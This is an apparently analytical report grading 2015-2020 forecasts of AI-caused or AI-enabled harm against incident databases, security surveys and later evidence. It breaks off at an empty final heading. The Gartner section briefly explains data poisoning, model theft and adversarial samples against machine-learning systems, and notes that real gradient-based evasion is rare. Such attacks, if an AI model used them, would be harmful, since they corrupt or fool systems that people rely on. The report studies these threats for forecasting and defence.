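# The Track Record of Near-Term AI Incident Predictions Made from 2015 to 2020

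## What counts as a dated prediction and how it is scored

Between 2015 and 2020, AI researchers, security companies, technology firms and campaigners publicly predicted that AI would soon do serious harm or help people to do it. They expected automated cyberattacks, infrastructure failures, weapons that pick their own targets, biological attacks and faked political videos. Others replied at the time that no such harm was near. Most of the dates they had in mind have now passed, but many of these statements are hard to check because it is unclear what would have had to happen, and by when, for them to be true.

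Two statements from 2018 show the difference between a dated prediction and a general warning. In November, the network security company WatchGuard published eight predictions for 2019, including that criminals "will create malicious chatbots" to talk people into clicking links, downloading files or giving up private information. Earlier that year, in February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, described how people might misuse AI. One of its co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned in the University of Cambridge press release *Global AI experts sound the alarm* that the world "could become fraught with day-to-day hazards from the misuse of AI".

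Anyone can score WatchGuard's prediction because it has an event, a date and a threshold, though the threshold is so low that, read literally, one criminal with one working chatbot would meet it. Ó hÉigeartaigh's sentence has none of these. "Hazards" could mean anything from spam to assassination, "day-to-day" sets no definite frequency, and "could" holds whether or not the hazards arrive. He added that the report covered the next five to ten years, which gives a period but no event, so even in 2028 no fact will prove the sentence false. This is hardly a criticism of him, since people don't write press statements to be scored.

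The score also depends on who assigns it. WatchGuard (2019) scored its own predictions at four and a half out of eight. The chatbot prediction is not among the four passes or the half, so it must be among the three that the company counted as not yet fulfilled. The half mark went to a forecast that an attacker would hold the internet hostage by attacking one of its basic protocols. An independent judge might well have given that forecast no credit, because no such attack happened. WatchGuard's evidence that one was possible was that network operators had misrouted traffic several times, in some cases plainly by accident.

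### Which statements count

A prediction counts if someone publicly forecast, between 2015 and 2020, that AI would cause or enable a recognisable kind of harm within about ten years. Harm is AI-caused when it results from a system's own error or action, such as a self-driving car failing to brake, and AI-enabled when people use AI as a tool, as WatchGuard expected criminals to do. The deadline can come from the context, so every item on a company's list of "predictions for 2019" has a deadline of 31 December 2019.

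This rule excludes forecasts of progress, such as the year in which a machine will match people at some task, because they concern ability, not harm. It also excludes calls for regulation unless the campaigner says what will happen, and roughly when, if nobody acts. A campaigner can seek a ban on a weapon because even a small chance of disaster is too much, without expecting a disaster. Predictions that no harm will occur are included. If someone announced in 2019 that a new AI system would do no damage, the same rules apply as if they had predicted damage, because they took the same risk of being wrong.

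### Could, probably and will

WatchGuard wrote that criminals *will* build the chatbots in 2019, so a year without an attack would refute its prediction. If it had written that they *probably would*, such a year would have counted against the prediction without refuting it, since improbable things do happen. If it had written that they *could*, a laboratory demonstration would have proved the prediction right, and a year without an attack would not have proved it wrong.

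Graders disagree about how to treat predictions that something "may" or "could" happen. The programmer Dan Luu, who in 2022 graded the old predictions of well-known futurists, left out every statement that something "may" happen because such a statement is true whatever happens. That policy is reasonable for books full of bold claims, but it would exclude much of the material on AI harm, where careful authors wrote "could" very often. This report therefore includes these statements, and the verdict records whether the harm occurred. An author who wrote only that a harm could occur was not wrong if it didn't, and gets little credit if it did.

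Scenarios raise a related difficulty. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, sorted predictions about AI into four types:

- timelines and outcomes, which give a date for some milestone
- scenarios, which are conditional: if certain circumstances hold, a certain outcome follows
- plans, which are conditional on someone carrying out a particular method of reaching a goal
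- issues and metastatements, which concern obstacles to AI or the field as a whole

Their example of a scenario is that if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow. If nobody builds one, the claim is untested, so marking it wrong would be a mistake.

Many threat scenarios from these years are less specific than dated predictions. They are short stories about one imagined attack. The 2018 report has "Forecasting" in its subtitle, but Ó hÉigeartaigh used the word "imagined" to describe what it did. A story almost never comes true in every detail. If it has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). The fair test is therefore whether the kind of harm in the story occurred.

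*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) systematically extracts 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario published in April 2025, and gives each a status with evidence for and against. After a year, 14 were confirmed and 9 were not yet testable. The list depends on one person's judgment about which sentences in the story were claims about the world, and another reader would have divided the story into different predictions.

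### Two verdicts for each prediction

Scoring needs a resolution criterion, the observable fact that settles whether the prediction came true. Once that is fixed, there are four possible verdicts:

- Happened: at least one documented event fits the description, at the stated scale if the author gave one.
- Happened in limited form: real harm of the predicted kind occurred, but it was smaller, rarer or narrower than the author described.
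- Did not happen: there is no documented case of the harm. Researchers' demonstrations belong here, and so do accidents that merely show an attack would have been possible.
- Cannot be resolved: the wording fixes no observable event, or nobody has the records to check it.

By this standard, WatchGuard's half mark becomes "did not happen". The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that publishes forecasts and grades them a year later, is more generous. It allows a "partial" when a threshold was approached but not crossed, or when the predicted trend occurred but at a different company. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Giving partials half credit instead of none raises the success rate from 48% to 57%.

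Each prediction gets two verdicts, one at its own deadline and one as of December 2026, because being wrong and being early are different errors. In 2018, the State of AI report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. State of AI marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A single verdict would hide either the mistake about timing or the fact that the prediction had anticipated a real development. The Parallax's *How cybersecurity forecasts got 2018 wrong* makes the same point about predictions of harm, noting that the failure of a prophecy of doom "may only be a temporary error".

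Given enough years, many possible harms will happen somewhere, so a later verdict favours anyone who raises an alarm. The present verdict therefore never replaces the deadline verdict. As State of AI rightly says, "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast." The present verdict helps separate people who misjudged the danger from people who misjudged only its speed. Denials are also held to their deadlines. If someone said in 2019 that no harm would come within two years, and none did, an attack in 2025 does not make that person wrong.

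When an author gave a range of dates, the deadline is the end of the range. If that date is after December 2026 and the event has not occurred, the deadline verdict is "cannot be resolved" for now.

### Forecasts with a number attached

The Brier score gives a finer measure when a forecaster states a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it does not. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

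Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, the forecaster's expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Announcing any other probability, whether to sound alarming or prudent, makes the expected score worse.

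A single score means very little. Even if 60% is exactly the right probability, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Averages can also mislead when events are rare, because a forecaster who always rules the event out scores almost as well as one who gives the correct probability. If a kind of attack has a 5% chance of occurring each year, a forecaster who says 60% every year will average 0.35, one who says 0% will average 0.05, and one who says 5% will average 0.0475.

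In 2022 a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) to predict threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved. Individual forecasters did no better on them than simply assuming that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned improbable events that did not occur.

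Most predictions of AI harm from 2015 to 2020 carry no probability. Even the people who bet on deepfakes mainly agreed on the terms of a bet rather than stating probabilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that forecasters use "possibly" and "likely" for hugely different degrees of confidence, so a grader can't reliably convert these words into numbers. If the event doesn't happen, a "likely" read as 60% gets a Brier score of 0.36, and one read as 90% gets 0.81. The score would depend more on the grader's guess than on what the forecaster wrote, so most of these predictions have to be graded in words.

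### What earlier graders learned

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers had assembled through a systematic literature search. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of earlier failed predictions. The most common forecast, regardless of who made it, put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away.

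The 2014 paper is more useful for method. Armstrong and colleagues recommend finding the most reasonable falsifiable version of a claim before asking whether it is true, and they warn against stretching an opponent's claim or shrinking one's own. Both are tempting with predictions of AI harm. For example, a sceptic can judge a warning about autonomous weapons false by taking it to mean robot armies, while a sympathiser can judge it true by taking it to mean that some drone somewhere will choose a target.

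Luu shows how much scores depend on strict grading. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86% accuracy. Luu graded the same predictions as written and found 4 of 59 correct, or 7%. The most accurate futurist whose predictions were precise enough to score reached 10%. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who wrote about his own industry, scored 4.5 out of 9 under strict grading and would have scored 7 or 8 if roughly correct predictions counted.

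Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, reached a more favourable conclusion about a different group, the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Asimov and Clarke got about half their long-range predictions right and Heinlein about 35%. Luu objects that these figures leave out near misses, and that the graders marked some statements correct that predicted nothing. The objection seems sound for predictions with a deadline, where near misses should count as misses. But Karnofsky's graders also rated how hard each prediction was, which a percentage alone doesn't show. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his bets, largely by taking the safe side against people with extreme opinions. Choosing such bets takes judgement, but it would not help anyone foresee a new kind of attack.

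Nobody appears to have published a scoring of the AI incident predictions of 2015 to 2020 as a set. Related work covers other subjects or earlier years. CANARIE's *Predicting the Future of Cybersecurity* (2023) grades security predictions made from 2014 onwards, and Forrester's *Reflections On 2020* grades the firm's own security predictions, giving an A only where the firm was right and had proof. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers AI progress rather than incidents. *How prescient was the early AI safety community?* (2026) is the closest in subject. It uses an AI model's assessments of four early texts on the dangers of AI, but all four texts date from before 2015, and the person who commissioned the assessments had not vetted them.

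### Which predictions get remembered

Any collection of old predictions depends on what people kept. A warning with a famous signatory or a frightening film behind it gets years of press coverage, while a forecast that next year's fraud will look much like this year's leaves almost no record, even if it is correct. People then quote selectively from the predictions that remain. Muehlhauser observes that people list a few prescient examples if they think long-range forecasting works, or a few embarrassing ones if they think it is hopeless. Forecasters also quote selectively from their own records. Luu notes that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise.

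Earlier graders tried to choose their subjects without looking at the results. Armstrong and Sotala used a literature search, Luu started from Wikipedia's list of futurists, and Karnofsky picked writers best known for their fiction. No comparable list exists for predictions of AI harm. The predictions examined here come disproportionately from documents that people still remember, so the share that came true would reflect how they were chosen as well as how accurate the forecasters were. Comparisons within a single document, such as a company's eight predictions for 2019 or a set of scenarios from a group of researchers, are safer. The list was fixed before anyone knew the outcomes, and a grader who scores all of it cannot select only the hits or only the failures.

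## How AI incidents are recorded and what the counts show

Scoring a prediction of harm requires a record of the harm that occurred. The two most used public records of AI incidents are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Human editors maintain the AIID, which dates from 2020. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs AIM, which uses language models to sort news stories. Both depend on what someone, usually a journalist, has already made public.

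### What one entry represents

Each AIID entry covers one incident, which *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Editors attach every article, court filing or official notice about the event to the same entry, so a crash that fifty newspapers cover counts once, and a later lawsuit over it adds nothing to the total. The database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared.

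To decide whether AI played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. If a company's AI programme leaks staff data because of ordinary faulty access controls, they exclude the leak. They also exclude forecasts, laboratory demonstrations of an attack, and model errors that had no real consequence. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a flailing robot. A robot that detects its own fault and shuts down usually doesn't qualify. Editors don't investigate the claims, so an entry means only that a source alleged the harm.

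The AIM includes much more. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the news-monitoring service Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models label each group that concerns AI as an incident (AI led to actual harm), a hazard (AI could plausibly lead to harm) or unrelated, and assign a type of harm and a severity. New articles can be added to an entry for only four days. Later coverage will probably become a separate entry, so a long-running story can be counted more than once. Some hazards also have only a remote connection to harm. For example, the roughly 17,000 incidents and hazards that the OECD listed in September 2026 include a company's study of simulated AI agents that developed their own shorthand.

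Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, combined the AIM, the AIID and a third database, AIAAIC, whose editors also work by hand. They kept AIM reports only where harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it, and then merged duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the AIM, so only about a third of its entries remained as separate incidents.

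### The counts

| Period | AIID incidents | AIM incidents and hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–2017 | under 100 a year | series starts in 2018 |
| 2018 | under 100 | about 20 a month (old method) |
| 2023 | about 149 | over 500 a month by late in the year (old method) |
| 2024 | 233 | about 2,700 |
| 2025 | 362 | about 4,600 |
| 2026 | 257 entries added, February to July | over 4,600, January to August |

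The annual AIID figures up to 2025 come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) and the previous year's edition, which reported 56.4% more incidents in 2024 than in 2023. The 2026 figure counts entries by the date editors added them, and some of the incidents happened earlier. Even so, the pace of new entries has clearly risen. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, listed 101 for August to October 2025, and Atherton (2026) listed 148 for May to July 2026.

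Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years also keep changing. TechRound reported 346 AIID incidents for 2025, 16 fewer than Stanford HAI did, probably because editors had not yet finished adding that year's events.

The AIM figures do not form a single series, because the OECD changed its method in November 2024. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) used the older data and found a peak of 844 in one month of early 2024. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the current figures, which put the whole of 2024 at about 2,700, an average of 225 a month. That one month under the old method equals almost a third of the year's total under the new one. Joining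 the two series would therefore show a collapse in incidents during 2024 that was due only to the change in method.

For a breakdown by kind, researchers at MIT have reclassified the AIID's entries. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) gives their figures for 1,498 incidents:

| Kind of incident | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| Failures and limitations of AI systems | 314 | 21% |
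| Discrimination and toxic content | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 24 | 2% |

Deliberate misuse is the largest group of incidents. In 2025 most of it involved deepfakes, which made up 179 of the 346 incidents in the count TechRound reported.

Severity is harder to summarise. The MIT data gives each incident 30 severity ratings, which cover the direct, indirect and inferred effects for each of ten kinds of harm. The ratings are ordinal, so a higher number means a worse harm, but a harm rated four is not necessarily twice as bad as one rated two. Adding them up therefore doesn't give an amount of harm that can be compared from year to year.

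### Why more incidents need not mean more risk

The number of recorded incidents is the product of how often people use AI, the chance that a use causes harm, and the share of harms that reach the database, so the count alone does not measure the risk per use.

Suppose a database records 100 incidents in a year when people use AI a billion times. Some years later, it records 300 in a year when people use AI ten billion times. The number of incidents has tripled, but the rate has fallen 70%, from 1 to 0.3 per ten million uses.

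This assumes that the database records the same share of harms in both years. If it recorded half of them in the first year and a tenth in the second, the true numbers were 200 and 3,000, and the rate rose from 2 to 3 per ten million uses. In this example, risk per use rose if the recorded share fell to less than 30% of its old level, and otherwise the risk fell. Nobody knows what share of harms any of the real databases record.

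The share of AI incidents that get reported could have risen or fallen. Press attention raises it, since a chatbot's blunder that no editor would have printed in 2017 can now make headlines, but familiarity lowers it because the hundredth similar fraud is no longer news. The count also depends on definitions, since the same malfunction becomes an AI incident when a company starts to call its software "AI". Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, deliberately "cast a wide net", and their examples include a design flaw in Intel chips and a digital exchange that lost $137 million because the only person with the master password had died.

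*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) tries to account for growth in AI use by comparing an index of incidents with usage, and finds that incidents have become rarer relative to use. The index draws on the AIID, disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports to child-protection bodies and online platforms. Its makers suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing, which could explain some of the decline, although duplicate reports elsewhere in the index push the count up.

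The OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but its own team described the share as stable in a presentation. Both compare incidents with the amount of AI news, which is a poor proxy for how much AI is used. A surge in articles about AI companies' stock prices, for example, would lower the share even if no system became safer.

Aviation's much older reporting system has the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA collects voluntary safety reports from people in aviation and says these reports cannot show how often problems occur or give a stable trend. Atherton and McGregor likewise warn researchers not to present AIID counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure.

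Totals still matter. If harm per use falls by 70% while use grows tenfold, three times as many people get hurt. Whether to check a forecast against the total or the rate depends on what the forecaster predicted.

### Yampolskiy's prediction that failures would grow

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made the best-known prediction about incident totals. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) predicted that "both the frequency and the seriousness of future AI failures will steadily increase". (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke.) The paper later says more specifically that failures and deliberately malevolent incidents "will increase in frequency and severity proportionate to AIs' capability". *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019) repeated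 the more general prediction.

The evidence was a timeline of 16 failures from 1959 to 2016, which Yampolskiy said had "an exponential trend". Ten of the 16 date from 2015 and 2016, but this is weak evidence of a trend because recent failures are much easier to find online than those of the 1980s. The list also includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so it counts newly noticed kinds of failure. It leaves out hacking and other intentional harm, so it doesn't support the part of the prediction about malevolent incidents.

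Yampolskiy set no deadline for the prediction. In this report, near-term means within ten years, so the deadline was October 2026, and the verdict at that date is the same as the verdict now.

Yampolskiy's prediction that AI incidents would become more frequent gets the verdict "happened". The annual AIID count rose from under 100 to 362, and misuse does not explain all of the growth. Among the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' financial filings, system failures, which include attacks on AI systems as well as errors, rose from 92 in 2016 to 2019 (23 a year) to 378 in 2024 to September 2026 (about 140 a year). But the rise was not steady, since the annual AIID count stayed low for years and then more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. There is no way to judge whether the rise was "proportionate" to capability, because Yampolskiy gave no unit for measuring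 capability.

It was also a fairly safe prediction, because anyone who expected AI to spread would have expected more failures, even if each system became more reliable. Yampolskiy's general rule, that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", is even safer because it sets no deadline, so no amount of success can refute it.

Whether incidents became more severe cannot be resolved. The original timeline shows no clear increase. Its 1983 entry is a false warning of nuclear attack, while its 2016 entries include both a fatal car crash and a Go program's loss of one game. Scott and Yampolskiy nevertheless described a later version, which listed several dozen failures, as showing "exponentially increasing frequency and severity". Testing the claim about severity would require rating incidents from the whole period on one scale, and the ratings would still depend on press reports,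 which were much sparser in the early years.

If severity is measured by the worst incident of each year, it should have risen, because more incidents make a disaster more likely even if the typical incident stays the same. Suppose that one incident in a thousand is a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 10% with 100 incidents and about 63% with 1,000. Yampolskiy may have meant something like this, but he never specifies in the paper whether "seriousness" refers to the typical failure, the worst one or the sum.

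### What never reaches the databases

If an army uses an autonomous weapon in secret, there is no article for an editor to attach or a language model to classify. The World Internet Conference deliberately excludes military AI from its report. Slow harms are missing because they rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) makes this point about incidents involving children, giving growing dependence on a chatbot and subtle persuasion as examples.

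Companies seldom fill the gaps in incident records. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that would matter to a reasonable investor. In a November 2026 study, Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents in which a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. In half of them, the company did not disclose that type of risk either beforehand or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, which rarely cost the company anything.

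The share of incidents that companies did not disclose fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test was lenient, since a general sentence about the company's AI could count as disclosure. The study also includes only incidents that had already become public, so it cannot show how many stayed secret. It excludes OpenAI and other companies that do not file with the regulator.

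It can be hard to tell whether AI was involved in a publicly known harm. A phishing email carries no reliable sign of whether a person or a language model wrote it, and malware found on a server may give little evidence of how the attacker produced it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to check that a source establishes the use of AI and doesn't rely on suspicion or an unreliable detector. If the evidence later proves unsound, editors may have to reclassify or remove the entry. These rules are sensible, but they probably cause AI-enabled cyberattacks to be undercounted relative to deepfakes, where the AI-made product is visible.

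The evidence is therefore uneven across types of harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 2018 misuse report, co-led the World Internet Conference's report, also from November 2026. It finds strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud, and continuing harm from synthetic and false content. For critical systems such as hospitals and power supply, it cites more high-risk deployments and rising risks of failure, which are evidence of exposure more than of damage. Effects on work and education are still emerging. For catastrophic risks, the evidence comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement. The report also cites rapidly rising incident numbers to support its severity rating for crime and misuse, although one of its footnotes warns that growth in records is not growth in actual incidence.

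How incidents are recorded affects how confidently we can say that a predicted incident did not happen. Atherton and McGregor caution that a lack of records is not evidence that a sector or country has had no incidents. The absence of reports is strong evidence against a prediction that AI would black out a city, because people would notice a blackout, but it is much weaker evidence against a prediction that criminals would use AI to write malware.

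## Security professionals' predictions of AI cyberattacks and infrastructure failures

In 2017 several security companies asked security professionals whether attackers would soon use AI. Trade publications reported the answers as forecasts, usually with a percentage. The percentage was the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, not the probability of an attack.

### A poll of 100 people

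Cylance, a company that sold antivirus software based on machine learning, polled 100 attendees at Black Hat, an annual security conference in Las Vegas, in July 2017. *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (1 August 2017) reports that 62% saw a "high possibility that AI could be used by hackers for offensive purposes".

Cylance was less careful elsewhere on the page. It wrote in a section heading that criminals would "likely" use AI this way in the next 12 months, and below the title that 62% of experts believed AI "will be used for cyberattacks in the coming year". SC Media then headlined its story *Hackers will weaponize AI, survey says*. The version with "likely" is the fairest to score, and its deadline was about August 2018.

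The 62% share of respondents who said yes doesn't show how confident anyone was, so it can't be read as a 62% probability of an AI attack. The same share is compatible with very different average probabilities. If, among 100 respondents, the 62 who said yes put the chance at 90% and the other 38 put it at 40%, the average is 71%. If the two groups instead put it at 55% and 5%, the average is 36%.

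The 62% figure also cannot be checked as a probability. Of every 100 events that a good forecaster rates at 62%, about 62 should happen. Cylance asked 100 people about a single event, so everyone who expected it would be right or wrong together. Someone could compute a Brier score of 0.38 from the poll (0.62 squared, if no attack occurred), but no respondent gave a 62% probability. With only 100 respondents, chance alone could have moved the result by nine or ten points either way, even if Cylance had drawn them at random from the profession.

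Cylance had an obvious interest in the survey's result. Its post describes the threat and then immediately presents AI as the remedy, calling it perhaps "the best hope for slowing the tide of cyberattacks". The company also chose the question, the audience and the headline, though none of this means the respondents were insincere.

The prediction is rated "did not happen" as of its August 2018 deadline. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published that February, described several hypothetical AI-driven hacks, but the only publicly known offensive uses it cited were experiments by security researchers. No well-documented criminal case seems to have emerged by August. The rating is weak, because a criminal who used machine learning to pick victims from a stolen mailing list would have met Cylance's description without anyone noticing.

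### Two more surveys with something to sell

A few months earlier, another security company, Carbon Black, had published a much calmer forecast in *Beyond the Hype* (2017). The report drew on interviews with 410 security researchers in December 2016 and January 2017, and excluded anyone who worked for a security vendor. According to Carbon Black, a majority expected security to remain a battle of "human vs. human" for at least five more years, with AI assisting people but not replacing them, though the company gave no percentage. Of those interviewed, 87% said it would be more than three years before they trusted AI to lead security decisions.

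This forecast is compatible with Cylance's, because a single gang using AI in 2018 would have proved Cylance right even if human attackers still did nearly all the work. Carbon Black even wrote that attackers were already using "AI automation", though it named no attack.

The five-year period ended in early 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, and people were still planning and carrying out cyberattacks themselves. Carbon Black's forecast therefore gets the verdict "happened". It was a safer prediction than Cylance's because it would still have been correct if attackers had used AI a good deal. Both companies had found experts whose views favoured their own products. Carbon Black sold a rival kind of antivirus, and its report criticises products that rely on machine learning to inspect files, which was roughly how Cylance's worked.

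The largest percentage came from Webroot, which also sold AI-based defences. The company surveyed 400 security professionals, half American and half Japanese, between 30 October and 6 November 2017. Webroot's *More Than 90 Percent of Cybersecurity Professionals Concerned About Cybercriminals Using AI* (2017) reports that 91% were concerned about hackers using AI against companies. Respondents could have been concerned about such attacks while thinking them unlikely in the near term.

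Others soon restated the worry as something more like a prediction. Schick (2017) reported on IBM's security blog that the professionals feared they would "soon" face AI attacks, although Webroot had given no date. Sjouwerman (2017), in *86% of security pros worry about a phishing future*, gave a lower figure, possibly from a different question, and added that criminals were probably using AI already. The example was fake celebrity sex videos, which harmed people but were not cyberattacks.

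Webroot's survey included one prediction with a deadline. Three quarters of the American respondents believed that within three years their company would be unable to protect its digital assets without AI. This prediction can't be tested, because companies suffer breaches with and without AI and Webroot didn't say how many breaches would count as failure. There were also few companies without AI to compare against, since 87% of the American respondents said their organisations already used it for security.

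### The same profession on a more familiar threat

In June 2017, Black Hat's organisers ran their own survey of 580 security professionals who had attended the conference in the previous two years (Black Hat, *Portrait of an Imminent Cyberthreat*, 2017). The survey is a useful comparison because its question about a cyberattack did not mention AI. 20% strongly agreed and 40% somewhat agreed that a successful cyberattack on American critical infrastructure would occur within two years, while 30% were neutral and 10% disagreed.

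Black Hat asked respondents about a "successful cyber attack" but wrote in its executive summary that most of them expected critical infrastructure to be "breached". On IBM's blog, Schick (2017) described the predicted event as a "major cyberattack", which is a different and much rarer event.

The prediction came true in well under two years if a breach means that hackers get in. In March 2018 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI announced that Russian government hackers had gained access to the networks of American energy companies, though nobody lost power as a result. If a breach means that a service stops working, the best example before the deadline is probably that month's ransomware attack on Atlanta, which disabled court and bill-payment systems. City government counts as critical infrastructure under the official American definition, but most readers of the forecast were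 presumably thinking of power stations. On this second reading, the deadline verdict is "happened in limited form".

The natural example of a "major" attack is the one on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, when criminals infected the company's computers with ransomware and it shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast for several days. This happened almost two years after the prediction's deadline. AI had no known part in any of these attacks.

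Security professionals thus did better on infrastructure than on AI in the same summer. The infrastructure question was easier because hackers had been breaking into such networks for years, and respondents only had to predict that this would continue. About 40% of them also worked in security for critical industries, so they were predicting events in their own field. Cylance asked its respondents to predict something that had not happened before. Two surveys are too few to establish a rule, but expertise may well help more in predicting familiar events than new ones.

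### Gartner's missing denominator

Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, produced the most precise prediction of this kind. Its analysts presented their top trends for 2020 at a conference in October 2019. Gartner (2019) announced them in a press release that includes AI security but no figure for attacks. The figure is in an e-book, Gartner's *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), which predicts that "30% of all AI cyberattacks" through 2022 will use one of three techniques against AI-powered systems:

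- Data poisoning: the attacker corrupts the examples from which a model learns.
- Model theft: the attacker copies a model, for instance by sending it many queries and training a second model on the answers.
- Adversarial samples: the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it, as when a few stickers make a car's camera mistake one road sign for another.

Gartner did not define "AI cyberattack", which could mean an attack that uses AI, an attack on an AI system, or either. People who repeated the 30% figure applied it to different sets of attacks. Maddox (2019) quotes David Cearley, the Gartner analyst who presented the trends, as saying that the techniques would feature in "30% of all cyberattacks". TechCentral.ie's *Anti-adversarial machine learning defenses start to take root* gave the figure as 30% of attacks on AI applications.

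The share depends heavily on which attacks are counted. In a hypothetical year with a million cyberattacks, 2,000 might use AI and 200 others might target an AI system. If 60 of those 200 involved data poisoning, model theft or adversarial samples, these techniques would account for 30% of attacks on AI, about 3% of attacks that use or target AI, and 0.006% of all attacks. Cearley's version, which covers all cyberattacks, was surely wrong, since most rely on methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched software and don't target AI systems. The narrowest version, which covers only attacks on AI systems, might be right almost by definition, because these techniques are much of what distinguishes such attacks from other hacks.

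*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the closest thing to a test of these predictions, surveyed 139 people working with machine learning. Twenty-four said someone had circumvented their AI systems. Asked what had happened, five described adversarial samples or poisoning, six described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

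The verdict on Gartner's forecast depends heavily on how these answers are counted. Techniques on Gartner's list affected 3.6% of the people surveyed. They made up 21% of the reported circumventions, or 33% after excluding the nine unclear replies, which would make the forecast look very good. But two of the five cases behind these figures were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. In another, workers labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared that automation would take their jobs. Grosse and colleagues also counted people who had seen an attack, not the attacks themselves, and one person may have seen many.

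Other research suggests that sophisticated versions of these attacks were rare. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that academic studies often assume more access to models and training data than attackers would get in practice. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) cites an earlier paper by Apruzzese and colleagues for the conclusion that "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Gradients show which small change to an input will most affect a model's answer, and researchers use them to design adversarial samples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (May 2026) repeated that there was still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

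That doesn't refute Gartner's prediction, because the total could be very large if crude adversarial samples count. For example, a spammer who rewords a message until it passes the filter has made one without using any mathematics.

Most companies also did not keep the records that a grader would need. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes Gartner's forecast and says that attacks on commercial machine learning had increased notably over four years, but gives no count. Of 28 organisations that Microsoft surveyed, 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a fuller account of the survey, adds that the organisations feared poisoning most, yet only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. A company without such tools or staff could easily miss a poisoned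 dataset. Gartner's prediction is therefore graded "cannot be resolved", both at its deadline and now, even though it gave a number, a date and three named techniques.

### How attackers came to use AI

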